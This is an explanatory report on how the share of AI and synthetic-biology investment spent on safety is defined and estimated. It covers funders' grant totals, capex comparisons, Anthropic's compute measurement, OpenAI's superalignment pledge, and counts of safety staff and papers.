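# Safety's Share of Investment in AI and Synthetic Biology

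## What the safety share measures

Companies, investors and governments put large sums into artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Both fields could cause serious harm through accidents or misuse, and some of the money pays for work to prevent that. People who want more of this work often say it receives less than 1 percent of the money invested in the two fields.

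The safety share is spending on safety divided by a stated total. Nobody can check a claim about the share until both amounts are defined, and published claims do not always state the total. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, says that safety research receives "only a fraction of the resources devoted to capability development". That wording would fit a share of 40 percent as well as one of 0.1 percent. A figure is useful only if it comes with the activities counted as safety, the total, the year and the source. It should also be clear whether the money was measured, planned or estimated.

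### The work on either side of the line

AI safety work is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Examples include testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent and studying how to stop a system that resists being switched off. Capability research is meant to make AI systems more able, rather than safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI company, separates the two by their results: capability research advances the frontier, while safety research builds knowledge that reduces later danger. The two are harder to separate in a real company, where the same researchers may do both.

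Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, systems and organisms, such as yeast with added genes that let it produce a drug. Its safety work includes biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety guards against the accidental release of harmful biological material or accidental exposure to it, for example with a sealed cabinet that keeps a virus out of a technician's lungs. Biosecurity guards against the theft or deliberate misuse of biological materials, tools and knowledge, as when a company that sells synthetic DNA checks who is ordering the genes of that virus. A survey of research grants could easily miss both expenses, because the laboratory pays for the cabinet as a running cost and the DNA company pays for the check.

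### What to divide by

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI mostly means data centres and chips. It is usually the largest available total, so dividing by it gives the smallest shares. The result shows how the scale of safety work compares with the scale of construction. It does not show how companies weigh safety against capability, because much safety spending goes to salaries, which capex excludes. Safety spending divided by capex is strictly a ratio between two separate budgets, not a share of either. The timing also differs, because a company records the full price of a chip when it buys it and then uses the chip for years, whereas a researcher's annual salary pays for work done that year.

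Much of the hardware also has little to do with building the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's research, training and serving of customers used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably still brings the total to less than half. Dividing safety spending by industry-wide capex therefore attributes to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, spending on many machines they do not use.

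Venture investment, the money that investors put into young companies, has a similar problem of scope. The OECD counted $258.7 billion of it for AI firms worldwide in 2025, but only $35.3 billion for firms in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Suppose, for illustration, that safety work received $200 million that year. Its share would be 0.08 percent of the larger total and 0.57 percent of the smaller one. Venture figures also record money raised, which a firm may not spend for years, and they leave out what Google and Meta spend from their own profits. For synthetic biology, the total can instead be a count of government grants, like the one made in 2015 for US federal research, which leaves out private investment.

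Most people probably take the total to be the research budget, which covers salaries, computing and equipment for all research. Safety research is part of that budget, so dividing one by the other gives a true share. But companies seldom publish this split, and a company that wanted to would have to decide how to classify each project that serves both safety and other research.

Research compute is a smaller total than all compute because it excludes what serves customers. In Gan's reference case, a company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety then has 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute (5 of 55). Reports can easily confuse these totals. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the company's own estimate of safety's share as about 6 percent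 of the compute used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12 percent of the part associated with AI-driven research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, for Bloomberg, reports this as 6 to 12 percent of "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". That changes both what is counted, since monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and the total it is compared with, since a company's computing resources include those that serve its customers. Business Today also notes Anthropic's caveat that compute undercounts work that depends more on thought than on computing.

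Papers are easier to count because they are public. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, used a "very broad" definition of safety and a machine-learning classifier. It found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a narrower definition, centred on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety rose from 0.5 percent of those papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from their dates, since Silva's figure for 2023, the last year ETO covers, is 1.5 percent. The denominators also differ, because Silva counts only papers from ten selective conferences, while ETO counts every AI article with an English title and abstract.

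These figures count papers, not spending. One paper may take a student a summer while another requires expensive computing, and a company may never publish its most expensive work. But papers do at least show some of what the money produced. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early overview of the field's finances, acknowledged that outputs and people might matter more than funding.

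Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a count of safety staff by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 for its own staff was much too low and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three gave an alternative figure. Headcount includes labour, which capex leaves out, but it doesn't measure how much compute each person has. The employee total also includes the sales and legal departments.

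### Where safety stops

The numerator can change just as much, depending on how safety is defined. Silva compared her classification with an earlier one by Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers they had classified as safety, only 27.3 percent were in Silva's safety class. Most of the others were in general machine learning or in a separate reliability class, which she had created so that ordinary reliability improvements would not be counted as safety.

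One rough test is to ask whether the spender would still pay if the danger did not exist. Developers often train a model to follow instructions by having people rate its answers and then rewarding the kind of answer people prefer. This training makes the model easier to control, but it also makes the model something customers will buy, so a company would pay for most of it anyway. A narrow count would include only the part that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Broader counts may include all of it as "alignment", the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment training makes up 18.2 percent of Silva's safety papers, and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic included alignment among the activities it counted as safety. A reader cannot tell from the word alone how much ordinary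 product training is included.

Most ordinary cybersecurity spending doesn't count as safety spending, since any company guards its payroll and its customers' data. The extra cost of protecting the files that hold a trained model does count, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards and use the model for any purpose. When one security team does both jobs, somebody has to guess how to split the cost.

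The dispute over fairness research is about whose harm matters. Silva's definition places most work on discrimination under ethics. She chose it because AI companies use it in their own safety policies, which she wanted to criticise. She thinks the distinction between catastrophe and mere bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. She has a point about the wording at least, since a hospital algorithm that refers too few Black patients for care causes serious harm through malfunction on any plain reading. Leaving such work out is a convention, and adding the 1,213 ethics papers of 2025 to the 1,282 safety papers would raise the share from 6.4 to 12.4 percent.

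Vaccines are one of the hard cases in biology. They limit the damage after a leak or theft but don't prevent either, and most exist because of natural disease. If all vaccine development counted as safety spending, it would be far larger than everything else in the numerator, but counting none of it would omit vaccines that governments buy specifically against an engineered or escaped virus. It seems most sensible to include only those.

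A laboratory's routine containment costs, such as cabinets, filtered air, waste treatment and staff training, are biosafety spending by definition, but they are rarely research. A laboratory could spend a tenth of its budget on containment and nothing on studying whether the containment works. Anyone quoting a safety share for synthetic biology therefore has to say whether it covers all safety spending or only safety research.

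### One company, three shares

A hypothetical AI company spends $20 billion in a year on data centres and chips, and $1.5 billion on research. Of the research budget, $60 million pays for teams that test models for dangerous abilities and study how to keep the models under control. Another $90 million pays for work that might or might not count as safety: $50 million for training models to follow instructions, $25 million for protecting model files and $15 million for fairness testing.

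| Safety spending | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams, $60 million | Capex, $20 billion | 0.3 percent |
| Safety teams, $60 million | Research budget, $1.5 billion | 4 percent |
| Safety teams and boundary work, $150 million | Research budget, $1.5 billion | 10 percent |

All three figures are correct, though a critic will quote 0.3 percent and the company's press office will quote 10 percent. When capex is the denominator, the definition of safety hardly matters, since even the broad $150 million is only 0.75 percent. If the company postponed half of its construction, the share based on capex would double even if the company did no more safety work.

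### Small, too small, and why

People who claim that safety gets under 1 percent of investment usually also claim that this is too little and that somebody's bad incentives are to blame. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Once the numerator and denominator are defined, the safety share can be calculated, but the result doesn't show whether the share is too small. That depends on how much harm the next million dollars of safety spending would prevent, compared with what the money could do elsewhere. A smoke alarm costs a tiny part of the price of a house, and a homeowner with a working one gains little by spending ten times as much. But even a 10 percent share could be far too low if the danger is large and the research is making progress. CFG contrasts AI with high-stakes industries such as pharmaceuticals, but the comparison supports a higher share for AI only if the dangers,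 and the cost of reducing them, are similar in the two industries.

Economists looking for causes would start with two effects, externalities and knowledge spillovers. An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If a company's model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the damage falls on people outside the company, so the company has less reason to prevent it than they would want. A knowledge spillover is the benefit others get from research they did not pay for. When one company publishes a better test for dangerous behaviour, its competitors can use the test for free, so the company that paid for it recovers only part of its value.

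Either effect would push safety spending below the level that is best for everyone, but a low share is not proof of either. The share could also be low because safety research needs fewer chips than capability research, or because too few people have the training to do it. Fellowships might ease a shortage of researchers, but they would not change what a company stands to lose when its product harms somebody else.

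## Outside funding for AI safety compared with AI investment

Foundations, wealthy donors and governments pay for much of the AI safety work outside the AI companies. Their money supports independent research groups, university laboratories, policy work and training for people who want to enter the field. In 2014 the whole field spent less than $2 million. The main private funders gave about $570 million in 2025 and may give about $1.85 billion in 2026. That 2026 estimate equals roughly 0.25 percent of the $730 billion or so that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital expenditure that year. No plausible correction to the funding total would bring the share near 1 percent.

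### From two institutes to a billion-dollar funder

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did almost all the work then called AI safety, and together they spent $1.75 million. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had safety programmes, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. These totals cover organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) from machines far more intelligent than people. They also include a rough guess at company spending, so outside funding alone was lower.

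In 2023, three funders gave roughly $80 million for work on severe risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4 million. The total excludes work on fairness, privacy and disinformation, the AI companies' own safety teams, and any university research that these three funders did not support.

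### The funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund, an online platform where donors choose projects to fund, keeps a list of the organisations that pay for AI safety work. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates how much each gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. For funders with several causes, Manifund tries to count only the AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is at the top of the list.

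| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from partial announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring material, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Plan in a job advertisement |
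| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Multi-year pledge, divided by years |
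| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Estimate |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1.85B** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and is one of the donors to Lightcone Commons. If he and Tuna stopped giving, more than half of the expected money would disappear.

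### Checking the largest figures

The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving appears to be entirely for AI, because the organisation reports its biosecurity funding separately. Manifund describes the $1 billion in one place as money for catastrophic risks, a category that would include pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September, the organisation was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and its separate figure for biosecurity was more than $150 million so far that year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also gives a figure of $1 billion, but that is the total for all its causes in 2025.

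The two figures for Coefficient's 2025 funding differ because they include different grants. Manifund's figure of $409 million is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient funds. The fund for advanced AI gave $324 million. The fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk gave $85 million, some of which may have gone to work on other dangers. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million may be too low, since its description does not mention AI policy, which the organisation also supports. Using the lower figure reduces the 2025 total for all funders from $566 million to $508 million.

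Most of the billion dollars for 2026 does not yet appear in public grant lists. The same two funds list $287 million in grants for the year so far. Manifund names three large grants missing from the lists: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research; more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. These bring the total to about $527 million. Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million in August alone, so publication delays probably explain much of the remaining gap.

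A commitment may also pay for several years of work. Redwood's grant covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI covers three. Counting such grants in full in the year of approval overstates how much safety work the money paid for in 2026. It does not make the ratio unfair, because capex similarly includes the full price of a chip at purchase.

The OpenAI Foundation's figures are much less certain. The foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, so it arguably shouldn't count as an outside funder. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", the problem of controlling systems more capable than people. The zero for 2025 looks right, because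 the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organisations that December, nearly everything the foundation gave that year.

The $250 million for 2026 is Manifund's guess. The foundation's own statement came in June from Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs its programme on "AI resilience". His *Resilience in the age of AI* puts the grants then close to completion at more than $130 million, spread over engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Only some of this is AI safety work. Better masks and indoor air cleaning, for example, would protect people from a pathogen whether or not anyone had used AI to design it. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients.

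Larger figures for the OpenAI Foundation cover all its programmes, including research on Alzheimer's disease, so they are a poor guide to its spending on safety. The latest come from 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), which reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions of dollars.

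Longview advises rich donors on where to give. On a page it has since removed, it told job applicants that it aimed to direct $200 million in 2026. In a later advertisement, it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it supports, including animal welfare. SFF's figure is much more certain because the fund publishes each recommendation, although it has already revised the 2026 total down by about $1.4 million.

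### Dividing by investment

In January 2026 the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion on capex that year. By the end of October their guidance was $720 to $740 billion, and they had already spent more than $515 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The guidance was slightly lower than in the summer because late deliveries had led Microsoft to cut its plan. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the full year at close to $750 billion. Safety's share is 0.26 percent if the total is $720 billion and 0.25 percent if it is $750 billion. The 2025 total was about $410 billion, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware.

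| Outside funding | Divided by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $566M, 2025 | Capex of the four companies, $410B | 0.14 percent |
| $566M, 2025 | Venture investment in all AI firms, $258.7B | 0.22 percent |
| $566M, 2025 | Venture investment in generative AI firms, $35.3B | 1.6 percent |
| $1.85B, expected 2026 | Planned capex of the four companies, $730B | 0.25 percent |

The two venture totals come from the OECD. If "investment in AI" means only venture money for firms that make chatbots and image generators, the popular claim is false for 2025, because outside safety funding exceeds 1 percent of that total even without companies' own safety spending. This definition is narrow because it leaves out most of the construction those firms depend on.

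Capex also includes things that have nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. And if frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, as Epoch AI thinks likely, one could argue for counting only half of the capex, which would double the 2026 ratio to about 0.5 percent. But the capex figure covers only four companies. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026. Adding all of that would lower the ratio to 0.23 percent.

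Safety funding is probably growing faster than construction, but the rise from 0.14 to 0.25 percent exaggerates the difference, because several funders in the table have a figure only for 2026. Coefficient Giving and SFF have figures for all three years from 2024 to 2026. Together they gave $209 million in 2024, when the four companies' capex was about $250 billion, and $386 million in 2025. Their combined giving rose only from 0.08 to 0.09 percent of capex between those years. It reaches 0.15 percent in 2026 only if Coefficient commits the full $1 billion.

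A stricter count includes only the 2026 money already reported by the start of November. Coefficient's listed grants and the three missing ones come to $527 million. SFF recommended $63 million, Astralis had raised or granted more than $60 million by August, and BlueDot and Manifund together had given about $16 million. The total is roughly $666 million, or 0.13 percent of the $515 billion that the four companies had spent by the end of September. This total is surely too low because grant lists lag by months, but it shows how much of the apparent increase still depends on announcements.

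### Errors in the total

The list counts some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants too. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its money through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even removing BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund entirely would lower the 2026 total by only $68 million, or less than 4 percent.

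Omitting some funders, however, makes the ratio too low. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave about $7 million in 2025. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI systems, has promised $5 million for safety research. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million in grants. The largest missing funder is the chip company Nvidia, which in October promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. Including them all would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the 2026 ratio.

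Manifund also runs Trace, a database that covers more than 800 funders, so there must be many more small donors. Trace has recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2007, which is less than 0.5 percent of the capital spending that four companies plan for 2026 alone.

The uncertain size of the expected gifts is a bigger worry than either problem. The table lists $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, based on a private communication, while Trace estimates $25 million. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had arrived. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety in the first eight months of 2022, then closed in November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Many grantees with later awards had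 to return the money.

### Government money

Manifund's total leaves out government budgets. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which later became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute employs its own researchers to test models and set up the Alignment Project, which funds outside research, typically with £50,000 to £1 million per project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund's total at more than £27 million, or about $34 million. Not all of that is government money. OpenAI supplied $7.5 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and two funders already in the table, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

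American programmes can have the same overlap. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. AI Forge, a newer programme involving the foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, helps run it.

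A complete government total would require difficult decisions about what counts as safety spending. The European Union's AI Office, for example, enforces a law that covers discrimination and consumer protection as well as catastrophic misuse, so only part of its budget should count. The American centre tests models for dangerous abilities, but it also works on technical standards that help companies sell their products. Military research on reliable AI could add a very large amount or almost nothing, depending on whether work to make drones hit the right target counts as safety research.

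Rough arithmetic suggests that outside funding would stay well below 1 percent of capex even with generous assumptions about government spending. If Britain spent its whole £100 million (about $126 million) every year and the Alignment Project spent its entire fund in 2026, outside funding would rise to $2.01 billion, or 0.28 percent of capex. If all governments together spent $500 million a year, the ratio would be 0.32 percent. Reaching 1 percent would take about $5.4 billion a year from governments, which is more than 40 times Britain's initial funding for its institute and would be hard to overlook.

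### Papers and people

Safety accounts for about 2 percent of published AI research in ETO's broad count, which is larger than the ratio of safety funding to capex. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, with an especially large jump in the last year, but AI research as a whole was growing too. Safety papers average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers in general. If both averages cover the same papers as the 2 percent figure, safety's share of citations would be about 3.5 percent.

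ETO's classifier sometimes includes papers that have little to do with safety, so the researchers treat the results as estimates. The estimates also leave out unpublished research and papers that appeared only in Chinese. The data end in 2023, before most of the growth in funding. Silva's narrower count suggests that safety's share of papers kept rising through 2025.

The gap between 2 percent of papers and 0.14 percent of capex exists partly because a safety paper may need no new data centre. But the two figures also cover different work. ETO's 45,000 papers average 7,500 a year. If the $80 million that the main funders gave in 2023 had paid for that many papers, each would have received less than $11,000, or perhaps two months of a researcher's salary. Universities, ordinary government science grants and companies such as Google, which is among the three largest producers of safety papers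 in ETO's data, must have paid for most of them. Chinese organisations contributed to 12 percent of the papers, yet no Chinese funder appears in Manifund's table.

If safety is defined broadly, its funding should be counted broadly too, including the part of every university's computer science budget that pays for work on reliability, transparency and privacy. Nobody has published a convincing total of that kind. The 0.14 percent figure covers only researchers whose funders set out to reduce severe risks from AI. Comparing the broad count of papers with this narrow count of money would wrongly suggest that safety researchers are unusually productive.

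Headcounts are scarcer. At the end of 2016 the largest research group in the field, at MIRI, had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* put the yearly cost of a company researcher at about $300,000, including overheads and computing. At that cost, the $566 million of 2025 would have paid for about 1,900 people, five times the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four AI companies. The real number is probably lower, since salaries have risen since 2017 and some of the money is spent on computing time or held by grantees until the following year. That number also includes policy staff, teachers and event organisers, so the number of researchers is lower still.

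## What AI companies spend on safety

AI companies also pay for safety work, but outsiders know very little about how much they spend. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research from 13 to 20 July. At that rate, Anthropic's safety computing alone might cost about $700 million a year, more than the $566 million that the main outside funders gave in 2025. Several other companies also train frontier models, so internal spending is the largest unknown in any estimate of total spending on AI safety.

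### One week in July

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research is now done by AI systems and how well the company oversees them. Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders could check it, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

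Infobae lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) among the work counted as safety. Some research serves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model's written reasoning more accurate may also make that reasoning easier for people to check. When work advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it calls the 6 percent figure conservative, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

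The rule is more conservative the more work fell into that mixed category. If another 10 percent of research compute went to work that served both purposes equally, counting half of it as safety would raise safety's share from 6 to 11 percent. If the mixed work took only 1 percent, the share would rise to 6.5 percent and the rule would make little difference.

The rule also applies only to ties. A project that was mostly about safety but also improved the product presumably counted entirely as safety, so the 6 percent would include some capability work. Projects that are mostly about capability but have some benefit for safety are probably more common, so Anthropic may well be right that the figure is too low, though the rule alone doesn't prove it.

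Anthropic also put safety's share of the research that AI systems carried out themselves at about 12 percent. If this research is part of the same total, it used at most about half of the research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6 percent of the total. If it used a quarter, it would account for half of all safety compute, and safety's share of the remaining research would be 4 percent. That remaining research presumably includes the largest training runs, which are mainly meant to produce a more capable model.

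A single week is a short sample. A big training run starting on 13 July would have lowered safety's share, while a round of safety tests before a product launch would have raised it. The week also came before most of the pauses and staff moves that followed that summer's security incidents. Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly, and a year of them would be much more informative. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together.

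### What Anthropic told investors

In September, Reuters reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company must describe its finances and risks before selling shares to the public. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the draft gave no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Safety research also competes with model development for researchers, according to The Indian Express (2026).

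Anthropic filed the public version of its IPO filing in October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the risk section at nearly a third of the 335 pages. The filing also discloses that Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* finds three main costs in it: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. These categories do not separate safety research from other research.

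The warning about unclear returns is weak evidence about how much Anthropic spends on safety, because a prospectus is supposed to alert investors to anything that might reduce profits, and safety research might. But elsewhere in the draft, Anthropic said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy systems. Both statements can be true, since customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files but may pay nothing extra for research that prevents a disaster ten years from now.

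Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, read the public version and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety. He may be right about the tone, but a company can spend heavily on safety and still avoid stressing the cost when addressing potential investors.

Anthropic is limited more by computing power than by money. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but it says in the filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has available. A chip running a safety experiment therefore cannot serve a paying customer or train the next model. This makes safety's share of compute a better sign of Anthropic's priorities than it would be for a company with chips to spare.

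### From 6 percent to dollars

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 allows a rough conversion into money. The first four rows use figures from Tom's Hardware, and the last row applies the 6 percent figure from July.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95B | 100 percent |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38B | 27 percent |
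| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.64B | 7 percent |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $5.93B | 66 percent |
| Safety, if it took 6 percent of the $5.93B | $0.36B | 4 percent |

The $0.36 billion is an illustration rather than an estimate of what Anthropic spent. The measured week fell after the half-year. The $5.93 billion also includes internal use of Claude, which may cover work such as marketing as well as AI research. And 6 percent of the computing may not be 6 percent of the cost, because Anthropic rents several kinds of chip at different prices. The real figure might be half or twice as large.

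The first-half figure still gives a sense of scale. Doubling it gives the $0.7 billion a year, without allowing for growth in the second half. Salaries are extra. If Anthropic had 300 safety staff who cost $1 million each, to use round numbers, its total would be about $1 billion a year. By comparison, all the main outside funders together may give $1.85 billion in 2026.

Internal spending could therefore change the comparison with capital expenditure much more than any correction to the list of funders. One percent of the four largest companies' planned capex is $7.3 billion. To reach that after counting outside funding, AI companies would have to spend about $5.45 billion of their own on safety, equivalent to five or six companies spending $1 billion each. Few developers do research on that scale, and Anthropic has a reputation for caring more about safety than most of them. Total safety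 spending is probably still below 1 percent of capex, but by much less than the 0.25 percent for outside funding suggests.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI had promised a much larger share three years earlier. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

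The words "to date" fixed the pledge at a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute, though people often remember it as a fifth of all the company's compute. If OpenAI's computing capacity had doubled every year, that amount would have been 2.5 percent of the total by July 2026. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without clearly breaking it.

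The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that its compute allocation had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

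The anonymous sources knew the team well, but some may have left unhappy, and none of them published the records. What should count toward the pledge is also debatable, since OpenAI had other safety researchers and the four years run until July 2027. Still, Leike's public complaint fits the anonymous accounts, and he would have had little reason to make it if the team had received close to a fifth of the company's 2023 compute. OpenAI probably did not give the team what most readers of the pledge expected. Such a pledge is hard to enforce because nobody outside the company can see either the team's allocation or the company's total compute.

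### Counting staff and publications

Researchers who can't see a company's accounts can still count its safety staff. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that AI companies neglect safety, roughly estimating that the people working on it "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" (Olson, 2026). This is consistent with Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff at four companies, which is about the capacity of a large airliner.

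Glass.ai's disputed count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic would be 2.2 percent of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed at the end of September 2026. Anthropic was probably smaller when Glass.ai did its count, so the true percentage at that time was probably higher. If safety's share of employees matched its 6 percent share of research compute, Anthropic would have about 320 safety staff. Safety's share of research staff would probably be higher still, because safety research needs fewer chips per person. However, an engineer who spends half the week on safety may be listed on a public profile simply as an engineer.

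*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counted publications instead of spending. The sample was 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a work as safety if its safety probability was above one half, then fitted a curve for each company to see how its safety share had changed.

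Safety's share of posts was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind, but clearly falling at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. OpenAI's sample averages only six posts a year, and the model received only titles. A commenter on a second copy of Finke's analysis pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which the program apparently missed. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work there over time, the share on its main site would fall even if the research did not change. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams may have started writing more.

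Another commenter raised the more basic problem that AI companies publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would copy it. They willingly publish safety work, which makes safety look like a bigger part of their research than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main models, which makes safety's share look smaller. Differences between the three companies' percentages therefore reflect what each one publishes more than what it spends.

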